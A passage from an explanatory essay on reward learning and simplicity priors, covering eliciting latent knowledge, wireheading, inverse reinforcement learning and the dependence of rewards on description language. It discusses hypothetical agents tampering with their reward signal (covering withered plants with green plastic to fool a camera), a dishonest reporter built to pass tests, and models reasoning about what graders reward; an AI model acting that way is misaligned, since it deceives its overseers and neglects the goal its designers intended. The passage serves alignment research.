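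Christiano and colleagues see more hope in a penalty on computing time. The direct translator may be able to reuse the predictor's inferences about what happened, while the human simulator has to make its own from the video. The penalty helps only if the training questions require inferences so hard that reusing them saves more time than any shortcut available to the human simulator. They could neither construct such a dataset nor rule one out.

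The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss a later proposal to favour reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state. A dishonest reporter can meet this test by using the state as a random seed to pick one of the situations a viewer would consider possible, then answering as if that situation were real.

### When the labelling process takes longer to describe

A simplicity prior might still favour the intended reward, because a description of people, cameras and records may be much longer. In the interview, Cohen accepts this for chess. "Reward comes from winning" is far simpler than a hypothesis that includes Earth, a computer that simulates the game, and a reward that arrives when the computer registers a win. An agent that can only move pieces would also have trouble finding a move that distinguishes the two hypotheses.

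The reply holds only if the agent has no other need for the longer description. An agent that works in a greenhouse or an office already has to model cameras and computers to predict what it will observe. The hypothesis that reward is what the camera records then needs only a few extra bits to point to part of that model. The intended reward still needs a definition of healthy plants, or of a good world. So the reply becomes weaker as systems become more general.

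Even a large lead can disappear when labels contain mistakes, but Christiano and colleagues consider mistakes the easier problem to solve. If training would select the direct translator from perfect data, it would still do so with some small number of errors. They suggest penalising an answer only when a person is confident that it is wrong, and checking or removing the few data points that most influence which reporter training selects. The direct translator remains the shorter description only if listing the mistakes as exceptions takes fewer bits than its lead. If the human simulator is shorter to begin with, removing mistakes doesn't give the translator a lead.

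### Labels from outside the process

Another reply is to gather labels in situations where the intended reward and the labelling process give different values. Cohen's interviewers suggested that the designers could hold a sheet of paper in front of the camera during training and tell the agent that the resulting reward doesn't count. Cohen answered that this message also has to reach the agent by some physical route, such as a button. The hypothesis about the camera then becomes "the number the camera sees, unless someone presses the button", which again fits all the data. But it is slightly longer, and Cohen thought it worth investigating whether many such additions could make it too long for the agent to consider.

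Christiano and colleagues examine a more ambitious version, in which a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels what really happened. A reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer would get these cases wrong. One that imitates a viewer who checks for every trick a human operator could have thought of would get them all right, but would still be wrong about tricks that no human could recognise.

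The designers can therefore use a better source of labels to rule out any particular description of the labelling process. But that source then becomes part of a new labelling process, and a description of the new process fits the new labels. To rule out every such description, the designers would need correct labels for cases that neither they nor anyone helping them can judge. Without those, better labels can still leave them with a rival that goes wrong less often and takes more bits to describe.

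### A reward defined on the world instead of the signal

In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard answers Ring and Orseau by defining the agent's utility on its model of the environment instead of on its observations. A robot that values healthy plants in its model gains nothing from a false picture of them, because its model also includes the withered plants behind the picture. This requires an accurate model. Hibbard considers that requirement reasonable because inaccurate models cause simpler and worse failures, such as someone being shot after mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

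It also requires someone to specify which feature of the model is valuable. If the designers have to learn this from labels, the labels still fit both "healthy plants" and "the key that someone pressed", because the model contains the plants, the supervisor and the keyboard.

### Whether a trained agent pursues its reward

All these arguments concern an agent that forms hypotheses about its reward and acts on the best one. The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reinforcement learning need not produce such an agent. In the kind of training Turner considered, a reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. A robot rewarded for tending plants may therefore come to value tending plants, much as people come to value their friends before they learn about the brain's reward system. The robot could understand that a key controls its reward and still not want to press the key.

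Cohen answers in the interview that some agents have to work out their goals as they go. An agent that faces a series of unfamiliar video games must learn from some observation, such as the score, what counts as success in each one. Whatever observation it uses acts as its reward, and the agent may be able to tamper with it. Cohen also thinks part of the dispute is about wording. One person may say that a chess program believes its reward comes from winning, and another that it just wants to win, but both describe an agent with a very strong initial bias towards one hypothesis. Turner's reply succeeds only if training produces that bias, which is easier to imagine for a robot with one fixed task than for a general assistant that receives new goals every day.

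Turner (2025), in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, still defends the main argument but withdraws part of the case for it. The earlier essay assumed that a system has no information about reward early in training, so there are no reward-directed computations for training to strengthen. Language models, however, learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins. Turner now thinks agents that pursue reward are more likely than he did in 2022, and OpenAI notes that several frontier models in training have reasoned explicitly about what their grader would reward. The argument also applies only to systems whose goals emerge from training. A system that runs the explicit procedure gives weight to "whatever the labelling process outputs" from the start, because its hypotheses include every program.

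## Inferring a reward from human behaviour

Designers could avoid labels by letting the system watch what people do. A gardener who waters the tomatoes and ignores the weeds reveals something about their goals without labelling anything. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to recover a reward function from such behaviour. As *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts, Ng and Russell argued in 2000 that a reward function often describes behaviour much more briefly than a list of what to do in every situation. A system with the right reward function may also do better than the person it watched, instead of copying that person's mistakes.

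But behaviour also depends on how well people pursue what they want. A gardener who floods the tomatoes may like wet soil, or may want healthy tomatoes and misjudge how much water they need. Most methods assume that people choose the best action, apart from random slips. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, found that without such an assumption, behaviour doesn't restrict the reward at all, and that a preference for simple explanations doesn't solve the problem.

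### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by two functions. The reward function R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy, which is a rule that fixes one action for every situation. The planner therefore contains all the person's rationality, mistakes and biases. A planner-reward pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's policy π if

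p(R) = π.

The observer is assumed to know the entire policy already, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so further observation can't help.

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function.

Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward changes neither the best behaviour nor the person's preferences, so that ambiguity is harmless. The same behaviour may be best under two different rewards in one environment, but an observer can often tell the rewards apart by watching a fully rational person in other environments. If the observer doesn't know how rational the person is, watching them in more environments may not help.

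A system that acts under this ignorance can do very badly. Regret is the value a policy loses compared with the best policy for the true reward. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues showing that, whatever policy the system follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half the largest possible for any policy and any reward. Every reward function is compatible with the person's behaviour, so observing that behaviour can't rule this one out.

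### A person who overeats

Suppose a person at dinner can either eat or stop, and eats whether hungry or full. Friends would say that the person wants to be healthy but finds food hard to resist.

If we allow only rewards of 0 and 1 for now, the four combinations of situation and action give 16 reward functions. There are also four policies. A planner assigns one policy to each reward function, so there are 4^16, or about 4.3 billion, planners. For each reward function, exactly a quarter of the planners return the observed policy. An observer who starts with all pairs of planner and reward function equally probable therefore gives each reward function a probability of 1/16 both before and after seeing the policy.

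With negative rewards allowed too, all of these pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward | What the person is like | How a robot would raise this reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the better action, but always eats if food is in reach | Health: 1 for eating when hungry or stopping when full, otherwise 0 | Wants health, gives in to temptation | Clear the table once the person is full |
| Indifferent: eats whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Wants nothing | No action makes a difference |
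| Greedy: picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for eating, 0 for stopping | Wants to eat and never errs | Keep serving food |
| Anti-greedy: picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for eating, 0 for stopping | Hates eating and always errs | Take the food away, even from a hungry person |
| Picks the worse action, but always eats if food is in reach | The negative of health | Wants to be unhealthy | Starve the hungry and feed the full |

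### Why simplicity doesn't choose the right pair

Preferring the pair with the shortest description does little to rule out "degenerate" pairs like the three in the middle of the table. Every policy, however complicated, has such pairs, and Armstrong and Mindermann show that their descriptions are always nearly as short as that of the shortest compatible pair.

Suppose the shortest program that outputs a compatible pair (p, R) has K bits. We can extend it as follows:

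1. Apply p to R. The result is the policy π.
2. For the indifferent pair, write a planner that ignores its input and returns π, and add a reward of 0 for everything.
3. For the greedy pair, write a reward function that returns 1 if an action is what π would do and 0 otherwise. Add the planner that picks the highest immediate reward.
4. For the anti-greedy pair, reverse both signs in the greedy pair.

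These steps take a few lines of code, which are the same for every policy. If they add at most c bits, each degenerate pair has a description of at most K + c bits. No compatible pair has a description shorter than K bits, so all three lie within c bits of the minimum. For a person whose policy takes a billion bits to describe, c might still be 50.

The same argument applies to the last row of the table. For any pair (p, R), a short instruction can reverse both signs without changing the policy. The pair that friends would call reasonable therefore has a negative of almost the same length. If the negative is five bits longer, it still gets 1/32 as much weight.

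The size of c depends on the description language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language "c-reasonable" if these operations never add more than c bits. Someone could build a language that describes the reasonable pair with the single symbol 0 and gives every other pair a very long description, but they would first have to find the reasonable pair by other means.

Penalising slow programs doesn't remove the problem either. The indifferent planner runs about as fast as the policy. The greedy planner has to run the policy once for each action, but with two actions this adds only one bit if the penalty is the base-2 logarithm of the running time. Another suggestion, requiring the planner and reward to have similar lengths, excludes the three standard degenerate pairs, but a mixture can pass, such as a planner that is indifferent in some situations and greedy in the rest.

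### Is the reasonable pair longer?

These proofs show that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum length and that the reasonable pair and its negative have similar lengths. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the reasonable pair is longer than the degenerate ones, and they support this with three informal arguments.

They point out that human irrationality is very detailed. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A complete pair has to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of rationality also vary. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. People also disagree about the rational choice in the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds when an experimenter argued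 with them. A reasonable pair therefore contains information about whoever makes the judgement as well as the policy. Finally, philosophers and economists have long searched for a simple way to derive preferences from behaviour, and none has succeeded.

The weak point is that a pair can be very long and still be the shortest that fits the behaviour. In the dinner-table example, the reasonable pair is longer than its rivals because "always eat" is a very short policy. A real person's policy is long, and the shortest way to generate it might be from that person's wants and biases. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer than the reasonable pair, because they would contain it plus a few extra lines. Everything that Armstrong and Mindermann prove would still hold.

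The best reply is that a reasonable pair lets one calculate which actions were mistakes and how much reward each one lost. Paying more because of a social security number is a mistake, while paying more for better chocolate isn't. The degenerate pairs imply only that the person never errs or errs at every step. Because the reasonable pair determines the full list of mistakes, its program must be about as long as the shortest program that outputs both the policy and that list. Unless a short calculation can extract the list from the policy, the reasonable pair needs a longer program than the degenerate ones.

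Nobody has found such a calculation, but nobody has found the shortest program for a person either, and that program might make the calculation easy. The conjecture still seems likely, because the shortest program for a brain probably doesn't divide into one planner and one reward. It may have many components, and people would have to debate which ones a machine should respect and which it should correct.

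### The comparison with physics

The same reasoning might seem to apply to physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe as L(C), the result of applying laws L to initial conditions C. Given the history, we can write laws that output it whatever the initial conditions are. We can also put the entire history into the initial conditions and use laws that output them unchanged. Both of these pairs of laws and initial conditions are nearly as short as the shortest pair, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless for finding the laws of nature.

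The difference is in how people use the result. Two pairs that generate the same complete history make the same predictions, so either will do for someone who only wants to predict. Simplicity works just as well for predicting that the person at dinner will eat. But a robot that serves this person takes R out of the pair and pursues it with its own, better planner, so the choice of pair determines whether the robot clears the table or keeps serving food.

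This answer is incomplete, because physicists also ask what would have happened under other conditions, which they work out by changing the conditions C and keeping the laws L. If the laws just print a fixed history, changing C changes nothing, which is absurd. So physicists also need the right division between laws and conditions, and simplicity can find it only if the true laws and conditions are the shortest way to generate the history. That is plausible in physics, where a few equations cover every place and time, but according to the conjecture, the corresponding claim about people is false. The comparison therefore shows that near-ties in length don't defeat simplicity by themselves, but it gives no reason to expect the reasonable pair to be the shortest.

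### Normative assumptions

People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and these judgements often agree. Since the theorem also applies to human observers, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they didn't learn from observation. These are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as approximately rational behaviour.

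How much information such assumptions must supply depends on the unproved conjecture. Two bits are enough to exclude the three degenerate pairs, but mixtures and other close variants remain. If n compatible pairs are at most as long as the reasonable one, singling out the reasonable pair takes about log2(n) bits, or about 20 bits for a million pairs. If the reasonable pair is D bits longer than the shortest, the assumptions may have to supply about D bits. For a large D, the designers would have to specify much of the answer by hand.

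Some of this information might come from inside the person's head. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice holds a full house at poker, and only a pair of tens in Bob's hand could beat her. Bob is playing very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and judge from his confidence that he will win. The two rewards are exact opposites, but her algorithm would show whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. The parts of a brain aren't labelled, though, so this works only if the observer knows which part of the algorithm represents "the chance of winning".

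A wrong assumption about how people make mistakes can be worse than no assumption. Suppose a second diner is hungry on 50 evenings and full on 50. This diner eats when hungry and stops when full, except on ten of the full evenings, when there is cake. An observer assumes that people choose the better action 90% of the time and slip at random otherwise. The rewards "health" and "health, but always eat cake" disagree only on the ten cake evenings. Each of these multiplies the odds in favour of the cake reward by nine, so together they multiply the odds by about 3.5 billion, or 32 bits. If the words "but always eat cake" take 20 bits (an invented length), the observer concludes with odds of about 3,300 to 1 that the diner wants the cake. The observer has mistaken a systematic weakness for a preference, and more evenings like these would only increase its confidence.

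According to *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), Orseau and colleagues combined a random-slip planner with a universal prior in 2018 to estimate whether an observed system is an agent or "just a device". The fixed planner excludes the indifferent and anti-greedy pairs, but would treat the cake in the same way.

Even a robot that infers the right pair could threaten the diner's self-determination, which Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge their formalism doesn't yet capture. If the diner really wants health, the robot could raise the reward by taking over every decision about food.

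### Judging the planner by its competence

AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy thinks that behaviour can reveal a utility function after all. Soto (2022) explains her protocol, PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), in *Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, distilled*. The AI system looks for agents that could have prevented it from existing, picks out its user among them, and infers the user's utility function from what the user did before the system existed. To find agents in the physical world, the system relies on Kosoy's physicalist hypotheses, which describe the world without giving the system a special place in it.

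PreDCA assigns a utility function by asking how competent the agent would be if it had that function. It gives each candidate U the score

score(U) = −log2(share of random policies that do at least as well by U) − K(U),

and a probability proportional to 2^score. The first term measures competence, and the second penalises long descriptions. Soto gives the example of Alice, who takes an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato from a basket. A function that lists these four items fits perfectly but is long, so "pick red things" is the better explanation.

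Suppose that random policies toss a fair coin on each of the second diner's 100 evenings:

| Utility function | Evenings on which the diner chose well | Competence in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 90 | 56 |
| Health, but always eat cake | 100 | 100 |
| The negative of health | 10 | 0 |

The rule excludes the negative of health because almost every random policy would satisfy that goal at least as well as the diner does. This exclusion depends on the normative assumption that agents are better than chance at getting what they want. But the rule still favours the cake unless the exception takes more than 44 bits to describe. Soto reports the hope that simpler functions will leave out people's biases because biases are more complex. In this example, any bias with a short description would remain.

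*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) develops a related measure. It is the length of the shortest policy that does at least as well as the agent by a given utility function, minus the lengths of that function and the agent's prior. A function that rewards exactly what the person does scores about zero, because it is as long as the person's policy. But when the person is choosing dinner, a function that rewards health also scores about zero, because "do the healthy thing" is hardly longer than a definition of health, so the measure can distinguish goals only where good actions are hard to find.

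Even there, a program that searches through all possible actions is short, however long it takes to run. A commenter on the forum version, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda: Status 2023*, pointed out that very capable optimisers might therefore score low. Kosoy agreed, called the measure a toy model, and said that a realistic version would have to count computing time.

Kosoy also conjectured that a perfect agent's utility function is essentially unique. Another commenter pointed out that changing the function only in situations the agent never enters would not affect its behaviour. Kosoy accepted that the conjecture is false as stated, though other versions may be true. She also expects exact inference to work only for nearly perfect agents, who need little help. For anyone else, errors in the inferred function might cancel the benefit of the help. To address this, she proposes giving the assistant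 an advantage over the person, such as faster computers.

### Later work on imperfect models of people

Recent papers mostly treat a model of behaviour as necessary, and examine how far it determines the reward and what happens if it is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of error. The chosen class of functions may be unable to represent the policy, or the person may not follow the assumed decision model. In the second case, the method still returns a well-defined reward, but it may not be the person's.

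If the decision model is right, a modest extra assumption can remove the remaining ambiguity. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a result by van der Laan and colleagues that the reward is exactly identified if some known policy has an expected reward of zero in every situation. Knowing that "always stop" earns zero at dinner would fix the zero point of the reward scale. It wouldn't show whether the diner eats cake by preference or by mistake, because the answer is already built into the decision model.

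*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows the person's behaviour to fit a reward that is only close to the true one. Misjudging how random the person is then does no harm, because it only rescales the reward. If the diner is twice as consistent as the observer assumes, every inferred reward doubles and their order stays the same. A systematic bias can change the order, and the observer has to assume that this change is small. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) infers rewards from someone who is still learning, so it drops the usual assumption that the person's policy stays fixed. It also relies on weaker assumptions than noisy optimality.

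Another approach is to learn the planner from cases where the reward is known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) restates Armstrong and Mindermann's result and notes that inference can be very sensitive to errors in the behaviour model. It proposes collecting behaviour on tasks with known rewards and training a system to map behaviour directly to reward. Earlier researchers used such tasks to estimate how random people's choices are, or how skilled a driver is, given that hitting obstacles is bad.

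This would help with the diner if people made the same kinds of mistakes in both sets of tasks. But someone who makes few mistakes in a driving test may still be unable to resist cake, and no amount of watching that person eat can show whether the learned mapping applies. Also, if people supply the known rewards, the training data again contain labels, and labelling can introduce further mistakes.

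## How the description language decides what is simplest

So far, K has meant length in one fixed description language. The designer must choose that language, and in the greenhouse example the choice can determine whether the robot values plants or pictures. The usual reason for ignoring the choice is the invariance theorem, which limits how much a change of language can alter any description length.

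### The invariance theorem

Let U and V be two universal computers, each with its own language. U can imitate V, so there is a fixed string v such that U(vp) = V(p) for every program p. The string v is an interpreter, like the software that lets a laptop run programs written in Python. The proof has three steps:

1. Let p be the shortest program that makes V output x. Its length is K_V(x).
2. Put v in front of p. U outputs x when it reads vp, so vp describes x in U's language, and its length is length(v) + K_V(x).
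3. The shortest description in U's language is no longer than this one, so K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + length(v).

The same argument with U and V exchanged gives K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + length(u), where u is an interpreter for U's language that runs on V. The two complexities of x therefore differ by at most c, the length of the longer interpreter. This bound, called the invariance constant, depends on the two languages but not on x.

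A similar bound holds for the universal prior. The probability that a run of coin tosses begins with v is 2^(−length(v)), and after reading v, U behaves like V. So M_U(x) is at least 2^(−length(v)) × M_V(x). *Law without law* (2017) presents such inequalities as the usual reason for picking an arbitrary universal machine and defining everything relative to it. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes the resulting practice, in which researchers prove only theorems that hold for every universal machine and state all probabilities up to a constant factor.

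This matters little for long sequences of data. If c is 2,000 bits and x has a billion symbols, the two languages differ by at most two millionths of a bit per symbol. But a reward function doesn't grow as data come in. The designers compare its total length with a rival's, and a difference of 2,000 bits corresponds to a factor of about 10^602 in probability. Changing the language can lengthen one function by up to c bits and shorten the other by up to c bits, so the theorem guarantees their ranking only if their lengths differ by more than 2c. If c is 2,000 bits, the difference must exceed 4,000 bits, but the camera's lead in the greenhouse is only 20 bits.

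### Any single object can be simple

Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives an example of how large the effect can be. Let s be the result of a million coin tosses. On an ordinary universal computer, s almost certainly has no description much shorter than a million bits. A second computer prints s when its program is the single bit 0. When its program begins with 1, it drops the 1 and runs the rest as the ordinary computer would. The second computer is also universal, and the ordinary computer's programs need only one extra bit to run on it. But the probability of s is more than one half on the second computer, compared with about 2^(−1,000,000) on the first.

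The invariance theorem still holds. An interpreter for the second computer has to contain s, so the constant for this pair of languages is about a million bits.

Sterkenburg explains that how much the choice of language matters depends on whether one chooses the languages or the object first. If we fix two languages and then let a sequence grow, its complexity per symbol in one language approaches that in the other. If we fix the sequence first and then choose the languages, the difference between its complexity in one and in the other "can be literally anything".

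In reward extrapolation, many rewards are consistent with the labels. For any computable reward among them, Müller's trick gives a description language in which that reward's program is the single bit 0 and every rival's program is longer. The rule "choose the simplest reward that fits the labels" therefore excludes none of these computable rewards until someone specifies the language. Armstrong and Mindermann had to exclude languages like this to prove that degenerate explanations of a person's behaviour are nearly as short as the shortest explanation.

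A less crude change to the language is enough to change the result in the greenhouse example. In the original language, A, the program for "the plants are healthy" takes 300 bits. Suppose that 40 of those bits define a healthy plant. Language B is the same as A except that it has a built-in 10-bit instruction for "healthy plant", which shortens the program to 270 bits. The camera program stays at about 280 bits, because a 10-bit instruction uses only about a thousandth of the total weight that Kraft's inequality allows. The program about the plants is therefore the shorter one in B. These lengths, like the earlier ones, are invented.

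| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Camera shows green | 280 bits | 280 bits |
| Plants are healthy | 300 bits | 270 bits |
| Odds | about 1,000,000 to 1 for the camera | 1,024 to 1 for the plants |
| Average reward, healthy plants behind a muddy lens | 0.000001 | 0.999 |
| Average reward, withered plants under green plastic | 0.999999 | 0.001 |
| What the robot does with a withered bed | Covers it with plastic | Replants it |

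The labels, the procedure and the robot are the same in both columns. The definition of a healthy plant is now part of the language instead of the program, so it no longer adds to the program's length.

### Green and grue

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman raised this difficulty in 1955, before anyone had defined complexity by programs. In his example, an object is "grue" if it is green and has already been examined, or blue and has not. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, but if the next one is grue, it will be blue.

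In English, "green" seems simpler than "grue" because the definition of "grue" mentions a time of observation. Suppose another language has basic words for "grue" and for "bleen", which means blue and already observed, or green and not yet observed. Its speakers have to define "green" as "grue if already observed, otherwise bleen", so to them "green" contains the arbitrary switch.

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, applies the example to the universal prior. A two-line Python program prints zeros forever, while a program that prints ten zeros and then ones needs several more lines. On a "gruesome" universal machine, the program that switches to ones is the shorter of the two. Someone who has seen ten zeros and uses that machine's prior may expect a one next. Without a reason to prefer the ordinary machine, the framework provides no grounds for calling this a mistake.

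Ebtekar and colleagues note that any prior counts as a simplicity bias in some language, because one can give each object of probability P a code word of about log2(1/P) bits. If a designer gives the intended reward a probability of one half, for whatever reason, some language describes that reward in one bit. The reward's simplicity in that language gives the designer no further reason to prefer it.

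### Languages that keep an agent from learning

For an agent that acts, a bad description language can do harm that experience never repairs. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove this for the theoretical agent AIXI in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. For any computable policy π, such as "stay on the charging dock", and any small positive number ε, they construct a universal prior under which AIXI follows π for as long as π's expected reward under the ordinary prior, on a scale from 0 to 1, is more than ε.

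1. Let ξ be the ordinary universal prior over environments.
2. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π. The first time the agent does anything else, ν pays a reward of 0 forever. Leike and Hutter call this hell.
3. Form the new prior ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ. It still gives every computable environment some weight, so it is universal, and it corresponds to some description language.
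4. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ assign the same probability to everything it observes, so their relative weights never change. The agent always believes in ν with probability 1/(1 + ε).
5. Any other action earns nothing if ν is true and at most 1 if ξ is true, so it is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. Following π is worth more than ε.

With ε = 0.01, the robot is 99% sure that leaving the dock leads to hell, and it values leaving at 0.0099 at most. If staying on the dock earns an average reward of 0.02, because someone else waters a few of the plants, the robot stays. It may learn to predict perfectly everything that happens there. In a task that pays 1 for each correctly predicted bit, the same construction can keep AIXI on a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than tossing a coin. AIXI succeeds in that task if it looks only one step ahead, because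 the threat of losing later rewards then can't deter it.

A second construction works for an agent that cares only about its first m steps. The language adds m bits to the start of every program, which scramble the agent's first m actions before the environment receives them. Every sequence of actions has the same expected reward when averaged over all the scrambles, so AIXI has no reason to prefer one action over another. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior" that stops a version of AIXI with limited computing time from acting at all.

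These languages are contrived, and Leike and Hutter say they should count as unnatural. Their result matters here because hell is a claim about reward in situations the agent never enters, so it fits all of the agent's data for the same reason that "the camera shows green" fits all of the labels. Solomonoff induction avoids this problem only because its predictions don't affect which data arrive next.

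More exploration helps. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random from its beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true. Leike and Hutter discuss another exploring agent whose average performance approaches the best possible whatever the language, but it has to take actions that it knows are very likely to lose reward or be dangerous. A commenter on the forum thread *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid* proposed a long phase of pure learning, in which an operator overrides the controls and forces the agent to try things. One hour off the dock with a positive reward would refute ν, but not a similar environment in which hell begins only after the learning phase. Someone who knew when that phase would end could build a language that favours this second environment.

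### Averaging over all languages

If there is no reason to prefer one language, one might average over all of them. Müller looked for a way to derive the weights for this average from the computers themselves. In the coin-toss example, the contrived computer needs only a single extra bit to imitate the ordinary one, but any computer that imitates the contrived one has to contain s. Perhaps natural computers are in general the ones that others imitate easily.

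To turn this into numbers, Müller starts with any universal computer and feeds it random bits one at a time. Each bit can change how the computer handles the rest of its input, so that it behaves like a different computer. This produces a random walk among computers, which is restricted to universal ones. If the walk had a stationary distribution, meaning a set of probabilities that another step leaves unchanged, each computer's probability would be its natural weight, without anyone having to choose it.

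Müller proves that the walk has no stationary distribution. In an endless series of universal machines M1, M2, M3, ..., the walk moves from each machine to the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1. Suppose the chance of leaving the series is 1/4 at the first machine, 1/8 at the second, 1/16 at the third, and so on. A walk starting at M1 then has about a 58% chance of never leaving. It moves along the series and doesn't keep returning to any machine, so no machine has a long-run share of the walk's time. Müller compares the series to a computer virus, because each machine mostly imitates slightly altered copies of itself.

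A second proof, which explains more, starts with any computable way of renaming outputs, such as swapping the string for "the plants are healthy" with the string for "the camera shows green". If every machine's outputs are renamed this way, the machines imitate one another just as before, so a machine and its renamed version must have equal weight. Each machine has infinitely many renamed versions, and infinitely many equal positive weights can't add up to 1. The walk does settle to fixed weights on some restricted sets of machines, but renaming turns each such set into another that is just as good.

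Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will meet this ambiguity. The argument doesn't prove this for all conceivable methods, but it is strong against any method that uses only the relations between machines, because such a method can't take into account what the strings mean. A designer who knows what they mean can break the symmetry by hand, but that is again a choice.

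Someone could also give up on natural weights and average with arbitrary ones. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, studies this case. A "hyperprior" H gives a weight to every universal machine, and the combined prior is

P(x) = the sum over machines U of H(U) × M_U(x).

Young proves that the priors of this form are exactly the ordinary universal priors. Half of this can be shown with a machine that reads a code word naming one of the languages and then runs the rest of its input in that language. Given random input, the machine picks each language with a fixed probability and then samples from that language's prior, so its own prior is an average over languages. But it is also a single universal machine with a single language. Averaging over languages is therefore another way of picking one, and Young acknowledges that the outcome depends on the hyperprior just as Solomonoff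 induction depends on the machine.

In the greenhouse example, suppose the hyperprior gives languages A and B equal weight. The camera program has weight 2^(−280) in both, so its average is 2^(−280). The plant program has weight 2^(−300) in A and 2^(−270) in B, so its average is about 2^(−271). The plant program outweighs the camera program by 512 to 1, because the language in which a program is shorter dominates its average. If B has less than about a thousandth of the hyperprior, the camera program has the greater weight instead. So instead of choosing a language, the designers have to decide whether B deserves a thousandth of the weight.

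The hyperprior adds a way to learn from a collection of separate sequences. Each sequence shifts weight towards the machines that predicted it well, and the total loss exceeds that of the machine that generated the data by at most −log2 of that machine's weight in H. Like the earlier loss bounds, this one concerns observed sequences.

### Whether the choice washes out with data

Defenders of the universal prior usually reply that the description language matters only at the start. Neth gives the argument as follows. By the invariance theorem, each of two universal priors gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it, so anything possible under one is possible under the other. A classic theorem of Bayesian statistics then implies that the largest disagreement between the two about any future event almost surely shrinks to zero as both are updated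 on the same data.

The gruesome machine then causes only limited extra loss. Someone who expects blue emeralds loses a few bits when the next one is green, but their total loss exceeds that of the ordinary prior by at most the length of an interpreter. Neth grants this for the sake of argument, but objects that predictions still differ in the short run, and that the computable approximations people would really use need not converge at all. Sterkenburg adds that "almost surely" allows exceptions, since for any two universal predictors there are sequences on which their predictions never converge.

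Rewards pose a more basic problem, because labels that fit two rewards equally well never change the odds between them. Suppose one design team uses language A, another uses language B, and both receive a million labels on which the plants and the camera picture agree. Both teams will predict the next label of this kind almost perfectly, so they have converged in the theorem's sense. But the first team still favors the camera by a million to one, while the second still favors the plants by 1,024 to 1.

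The theorem allows this because it measures disagreement about events in the observed sequence and gives little weight to unlikely ones. If both teams think there is a one-in-a-million chance that anyone will ever label a muddy lens, even complete disagreement about that label adds at most a millionth to the distance between them. But a robot's reward function affects how it acts when its lens is muddy, whether or not anyone ever labels that case. So the reply succeeds for emeralds, where the next stone settles the question, but fails for two rewards that differ only off the training data. To distinguish those rewards, someone has to supply a label from a case where they differ, and that label would distinguish them in either language.

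### Languages that nobody contrived

Solomonoff induction isn't perfectly precise, because it depends on a model of computation. Vanessa Kosoy, whose protocol infers goals from how competently an agent pursues them, argues that all uncontrived models nevertheless lead to similar priors. Kosoy expects the same of uncontrived ways to extract a person's utility function. The results would differ a little, but Kosoy thinks a superintelligent system could maximise any of them and still bring about an excellent future.

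This is a sensible answer to million-bit shortcuts and to hell, since no language that programmers use has either built in. If the intended reward were thousands of bits shorter than each of its rivals, ordinary languages would probably agree that it is the simplest. But a lead of 20 bits is less than three characters of program text, and two ordinary languages can easily differ by more than that on one short program. Language B isn't obviously contrived either. A company that writes software for growers would find it natural to build in "healthy plant", just as a camera company would with "green".

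One could try to define "uncontrived" exactly by requiring short interpreters in both directions between the chosen language and a reference language. Müller's coin-toss computer fails this test because one of its interpreters is a million bits long. Leike and Hutter's prior may pass. They show that the interpreter for running the ordinary machine on the bad one needs at most −log2 ε bits, rounded up, which is 7 bits for ε = 0.01. The interpreter in the other direction mainly has to describe the ordinary machine and the policy, and "stay on the dock" is a short policy. Languages A and B differ by one 40-bit definition, so both would pass almost any such test. Leike and Hutter also point out that the test only replaces the choice of language with the choice of a reference language.

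Sterkenburg doubts that any argument for a natural machine can draw on the theory itself. The theory favours universal predictors because it proves them reliable on all computable data, but they all share that property equally. Any further reason to prefer one looks much like a reason to hold a particular inductive bias, a prior expectation about what the world is like. Sterkenburg advises examining that expectation directly. In the greenhouse, the designers would ask whether the language makes plants or pictures easy to describe, and whether they want that.

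### Measuring length from what one already knows

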